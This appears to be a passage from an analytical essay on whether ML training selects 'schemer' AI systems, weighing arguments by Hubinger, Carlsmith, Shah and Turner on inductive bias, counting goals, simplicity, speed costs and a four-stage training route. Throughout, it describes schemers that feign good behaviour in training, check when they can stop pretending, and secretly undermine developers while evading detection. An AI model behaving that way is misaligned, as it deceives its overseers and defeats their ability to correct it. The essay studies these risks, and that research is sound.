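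Hubinger replied that he does consider both. He thinks training selects for some combination of low loss and inductive bias, though nobody knows the exact trade-off. One can therefore fix one and study the other, asking which model has the lowest loss at a given level of bias, or which model the bias favours most at a given loss. He usually fixes the loss at the level he expects of powerful future systems. He also clarified that training puts strong pressure on systems to perform well, but not to think about training, and that an aligned system doesn't need to think about it.

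Carlsmith reports a related claim by Hubinger that the two questions are equivalent if one gets the constants right. Among models A, B and C from the section on weight penalties, C answers both questions if the limits are set at its loss of 0.115 and its complexity of 8. Yet no λ makes C the minimiser of loss + λ × complexity. If C were a schemer, someone who fixed the loss at 0.115 would predict a schemer, but training would produce A or B.

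The equivalence holds in one direction. The model the combined objective selects is also an answer to both questions, as long as the limits equal that model's own loss and complexity. But nobody knows these numbers before training, and a small mistake can change the prediction. For example, if the loss limit is set at 0.12 instead of 0.115, the simplest model that meets it is B.

Carlsmith was not convinced that the choice between the questions is unimportant. He imagined a buyer who searched very hard for the cheapest house but also had other criteria that nobody understood well, and said he would predict the buyer's choice mainly from price. This seems right if prices differ. But if a hundred houses share the lowest price, we cannot use price to predict which of them the buyer chose. Hubinger's assumption that saints and schemers behave identically creates the same kind of tie.

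Turner later went further and denied that anyone knows training selects on a combination of loss and bias, at least in the sense the argument needs. The theory of regularisation partly supports him. AdamW does not minimise the loss plus a squared penalty, and the results that link early stopping to a penalty require a convex loss. But comparing loss and size gave the right answer in the experiments on emergent misalignment, where ordinary training found the broad solutions rather than the narrow ones. The researchers compared solutions they already had, which is much easier than comparing imagined systems.

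### Does inductive bias only break ties?

If inductive bias only breaks ties, training can select a schemer only if it matches the best score. If training instead weighs bias against score, the system that the bias favours can win with a slightly lower score, whether it is a schemer or a saint. Hubinger and another AI safety researcher, Rohin Shah, debated which of these is true in 2019 while discussing double descent, where test loss peaks when a network is just large enough to fit its training data.

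OpenAI's *Deep double descent* (2019) suggested that effectively only one model fits the data at the peak, whereas larger networks can fit it in many ways and the implicit bias of stochastic gradient descent leads to a good one. In the *Alignment Newsletter*, Shah objected that whatever favours the better model acts throughout training, so it should also help at the peak. Hubinger answered that training in effect selects on loss alone and inductive bias only breaks ties, which are few at the peak. Shah replied that weight penalties are usually part of the objective from the start, and asked why they would act only as tie-breakers. In *Inductive biases stick around* (2019), Hubinger noted that double descent also occurs without an explicit penalty, so he meant an implicit bias.

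Ridge regression shows how both could be right. The penalty is always present, but with λ = 0.0001 it removes only 9% of a coefficient in a direction where the data have a variance of 0.001, and all of it where the variance is zero. A weak penalty therefore has little effect at the peak, where the harmful directions still have some variance, but it determines the result past the peak, where many of those directions have no variance. Shah had similarly suggested in the newsletter that regularisation may need directions in which the model can move without raising the training loss.

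A well-tuned penalty is strong enough to remove the peak, which it does by raising the training loss. A commenter on Hubinger's post pointed out that early stopping removes the peak too, and Hubinger agreed that this made sense. So in realistic training, inductive bias often does more than select among models with equal training loss.

Shah also doubted that a penalty could explain why longer training sometimes cures overfitting. In a ReLU network without constant terms, shrinking all the weights by the same factor rescales all the output scores equally, so if only the weight penalty acted after a perfect fit, no classification would change. In practice the loss also keeps changing the weights, and in grokking the loss and the penalty together can turn a network that memorises into one that generalises.

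Shah expected powerful AI systems to have too few parameters to fit all their data. That would rule out ties between models that fit the data exactly, but models can also tie without an exact fit, as with the mango shopper's two identical colour sensors. A large language model's loss could likewise be well above zero and still not depend on why the model behaves well.

### Counting possible goals

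Carlsmith's *counting argument* applies even if schemers are not simple. Saints, misgeneralised systems and reward seekers each need a fairly specific goal, but a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, as long as scheming is a good way to pursue it. So "more" possible schemers score well and, other things equal, we should expect training to select one.

Even if one type of high-scoring model outnumbers another, it is hard to justify concluding that training is more likely to produce that type. The conclusion would follow if training were equally likely to select each high-scoring model, but the types may differ in ways that affect selection. Carlsmith compares this to guessing where Bob went for dinner. There may be ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but if Bob prefers Mexican food, he may well have chosen a Mexican restaurant.

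*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* criticises Carlsmith's argument by presenting another with the same structure. Grokking provides a similar parallel. Suppose a network learns addition modulo 113 from 6,385 of the 12,769 possible pairs. There are 113^6,384 ways to answer the remaining pairs, a number with about 13,000 digits, and only one of them is entirely correct. If training chose among these at random, it would practically never find the correct one, yet networks trained with suitable weight decay often do. Inductive bias can therefore lead training to a correct solution even when incorrect ones vastly outnumber it.

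The result also depends on whether we count goals or parameter settings. Hubinger cites evidence that gradient descent finds a given function about as often as one would by drawing random weights and keeping those that fit the data. If so, we should count parameter settings. Suppose there are 2^100 schemer goals for every non-schemer goal, and that each extra bit of machinery halves the share of settings that contain it. If scheming needs 100 more bits of machinery than sincerity, for instance to reason about when to stop pretending, schemers lose their numerical advantage.

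Carlsmith uses the same invented ratio to show how selection can overcome large odds. If each step of gradient descent can at least halve the number of remaining goals, 100 steps are enough to overcome odds of 2^100 to 1, and a large training run may take more than a million steps.

However, this works only if the two types score differently or the inductive bias favours one of them. Otherwise, even a million training steps leave the odds of getting each type unchanged.

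Even a tiny difference in score could outweigh the counting argument, though. For an ideal Bayesian learner, odds of 2^100 correspond to a total difference in logarithmic loss of 100 × ln 2, or about 69. Over 10 trillion tokens, that averages 7 × 10⁻¹² per token, which is far too small to measure. Real training is not Bayesian and may miss such a difference, but the counting argument still seems to need the scores to be almost exactly equal.

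Carlsmith gives more weight to a looser version, which he calls the "hazy counting argument". He argues that there seem to be many ways for a system to become a schemer and still score well, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a specific reason to dismiss it. He admits that the argument is informal and unprincipled, and describes it as a move towards agnosticism about what training selects for.

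### How much simpler is a schemer's goal?

Hubinger imagines a system made up of a world model, a planning procedure and a goal. All high-scoring systems need much the same world model and planning procedure, so the types differ mainly in the goal. A saint's goal must contain everything the developers want, so it becomes more complex as their wishes do, while a schemer can have the simplest long-term goal available. If the developers' wishes are complex enough, the schemer is simpler than the saint.

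Carlsmith estimates that if a network with a trillion parameters uses 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept takes about a million parameters. Leaving one out would then save about a millionth of the network's parameters.

Even this is probably too much, because a schemer also has to understand honesty to imitate it. It therefore saves only the extra parameters needed to turn a known concept into a goal. If the network needs only a pointer to the concept, and it has 2^50 concepts (about 10¹⁵), an efficient code needs 50 bits per pointer on average. At one parameter per bit, a schemer saves at most about 50 parameters, or one part in twenty billion. Carlsmith offers this only as a rough guide and doubts that networks store goals so neatly.

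If training strongly favours simple goals, and "maximise hydrogen" happens to be the simplest long-term goal, then training should tend to produce systems with that goal, even if hydrogen never played any part in the training tasks. Carlsmith is sceptical of this odd prediction. One could reply that concepts which matter in training are easier to turn into goals, but that would also make saints and reward seekers more likely, because their goals come directly from training.

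These estimates assume that training favours short descriptions, but a weight penalty may not favour them. In a comment on *Inductive biases stick around*, John Maxwell pointed out that a squared penalty makes a model smoother without shortening its description, and that rounding the parameters does shorten it, but with no gain in smoothness.

Suppose a goal depends on a concept that the network represents with an activation of size a. For the concept to have an effect of size 1, the connecting weight must be 1/a, so the penalty on the squared weight is 1/a². Doubling the activation cuts the penalty to a quarter, however complicated the concept is. Such a penalty would favour goals built on concepts that the network already represents strongly, perhaps including the task itself.

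### The cost of scheming

Scheming also takes extra reasoning. Carlsmith notes that a schemer has to work out that a high score serves its goal, and keep checking whether it can safely stop pretending. If it also secretly undermines its developers, it has to avoid detection, and it loses some reward by departing from the best-scoring behaviour. Hubinger agrees that schemers do worse on speed.

Carlsmith makes a rough comparison using a network that can perform up to 10,000 steps in sequence. If a scheming system takes ten steps to decide to play along before it starts pursuing reward, scheming uses about 0.1% of the available computation. He generously estimates that a simpler goal would save 0.0001% of the parameters. He therefore thinks the slowdown probably outweighs the gain in simplicity. But the slowdown could be smaller if the system does this reasoning in parallel with other work,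 or remembers its conclusion instead of deriving it each time.

Ordinary training has no speed penalty comparable to a weight penalty. A standard network runs all its layers on every token, so a system that skips ten steps of reasoning does not finish sooner. Hubinger describes speed as traditionally more of a hard limit than a soft preference. Within that limit, extra reasoning matters only if it displaces useful computation, so the speed argument against schemers depends on how the extra reasoning affects their score rather than on a separate preference for speed.

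Developers could penalise long reasoning directly, limit the available computation, or require systems to plan in text that people can read. But useful reasoning also takes time, so a penalty strong enough to deter scheming could make the system much less capable, and a system that weak might have been unable to scheme even without the penalty.

Carlsmith also considers whether a system that cares directly about its task might do it better, just as someone who loves stacking bricks may outperform someone who does it only for money. He calls this speculative and gives it little weight.

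How much these differences matter depends on what Carlsmith calls *slack*, the extent to which training allows systems that fall short of the best score. He suspects that other factors, such as when developers stop training, could outweigh the effects of both speed and simplicity.

Under the Chinchilla formula, the predicted loss of a 10-billion-parameter model trained on 200 billion tokens rises by about 0.00005 if the model has 0.1% fewer parameters, and by about 0.00000005 if it has 0.0001% fewer. Repeated runs of a much smaller language model, described in the section on overfitting, varied by 0.008, so comparing the final losses of two runs would not reveal such small effects. They might still influence training, despite their size, if they pushed in the same direction at every step.

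### How training might arrive at a schemer

Another of Hubinger's arguments compares routes through training instead of finished systems. It applies if the result depends heavily on the route, as it seemed to when copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned on the same data, generalised very differently. In 2022 he leaned slightly towards the opposite view, that similar training runs end at essentially the same simple solution, and cited grokking in support. More recent experiments weaken that evidence, because many runs never grok, and those that find the same algorithm can implement it with very different numbers of neurons.

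The route that Hubinger considers most likely to produce a schemer has four stages:

1. Early in training, the system acquires *proxies*, rough goals that usually lead to a high score. In a game where the coin is always at the right-hand edge, for example, it may learn to move right.
2. It learns about the world, and eventually about its own training. It then understands what the developers want better than its proxies reflect.
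3. The score would rise if the system acted on this understanding. Training could correct the proxies, or make the system aim directly at what the developers want, but either would take many small improvements with diminishing returns.
4. Training could instead turn an existing proxy into a long-term goal. The system would then have a reason to use everything it knows about training to score well, so that it can pursue its goal later.

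Hubinger thought the last change was likely because it is short and simple. He thought it was less likely while a language model is pre-trained just to predict text than while it is later trained for something complex, such as human approval.

This argument partly answers Turner, because it describes how training could reach a schemer and not just why a schemer would score well. But gradient descent changes a system gradually, so training could follow this route only if a goal that extends only slightly beyond the episode already improved the score, and it is unclear why it would.

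Hubinger also argues that a schemer's goal would be stable. Once the system scores well for the sake of some long-term goal, its score no longer depends on which goal that is, so the gradient of the loss no longer changes the goal. He makes an exception for updates from regularisation. Weight decay, for instance, would keep pushing the system towards whichever way of producing the same behaviour needs the smallest weights, which might involve a different long-term goal or none at all. Carlsmith suggests that if a schemer stores the conclusion "do well in training", gradient descent might fix that conclusion in place and remove the goal that led to it.
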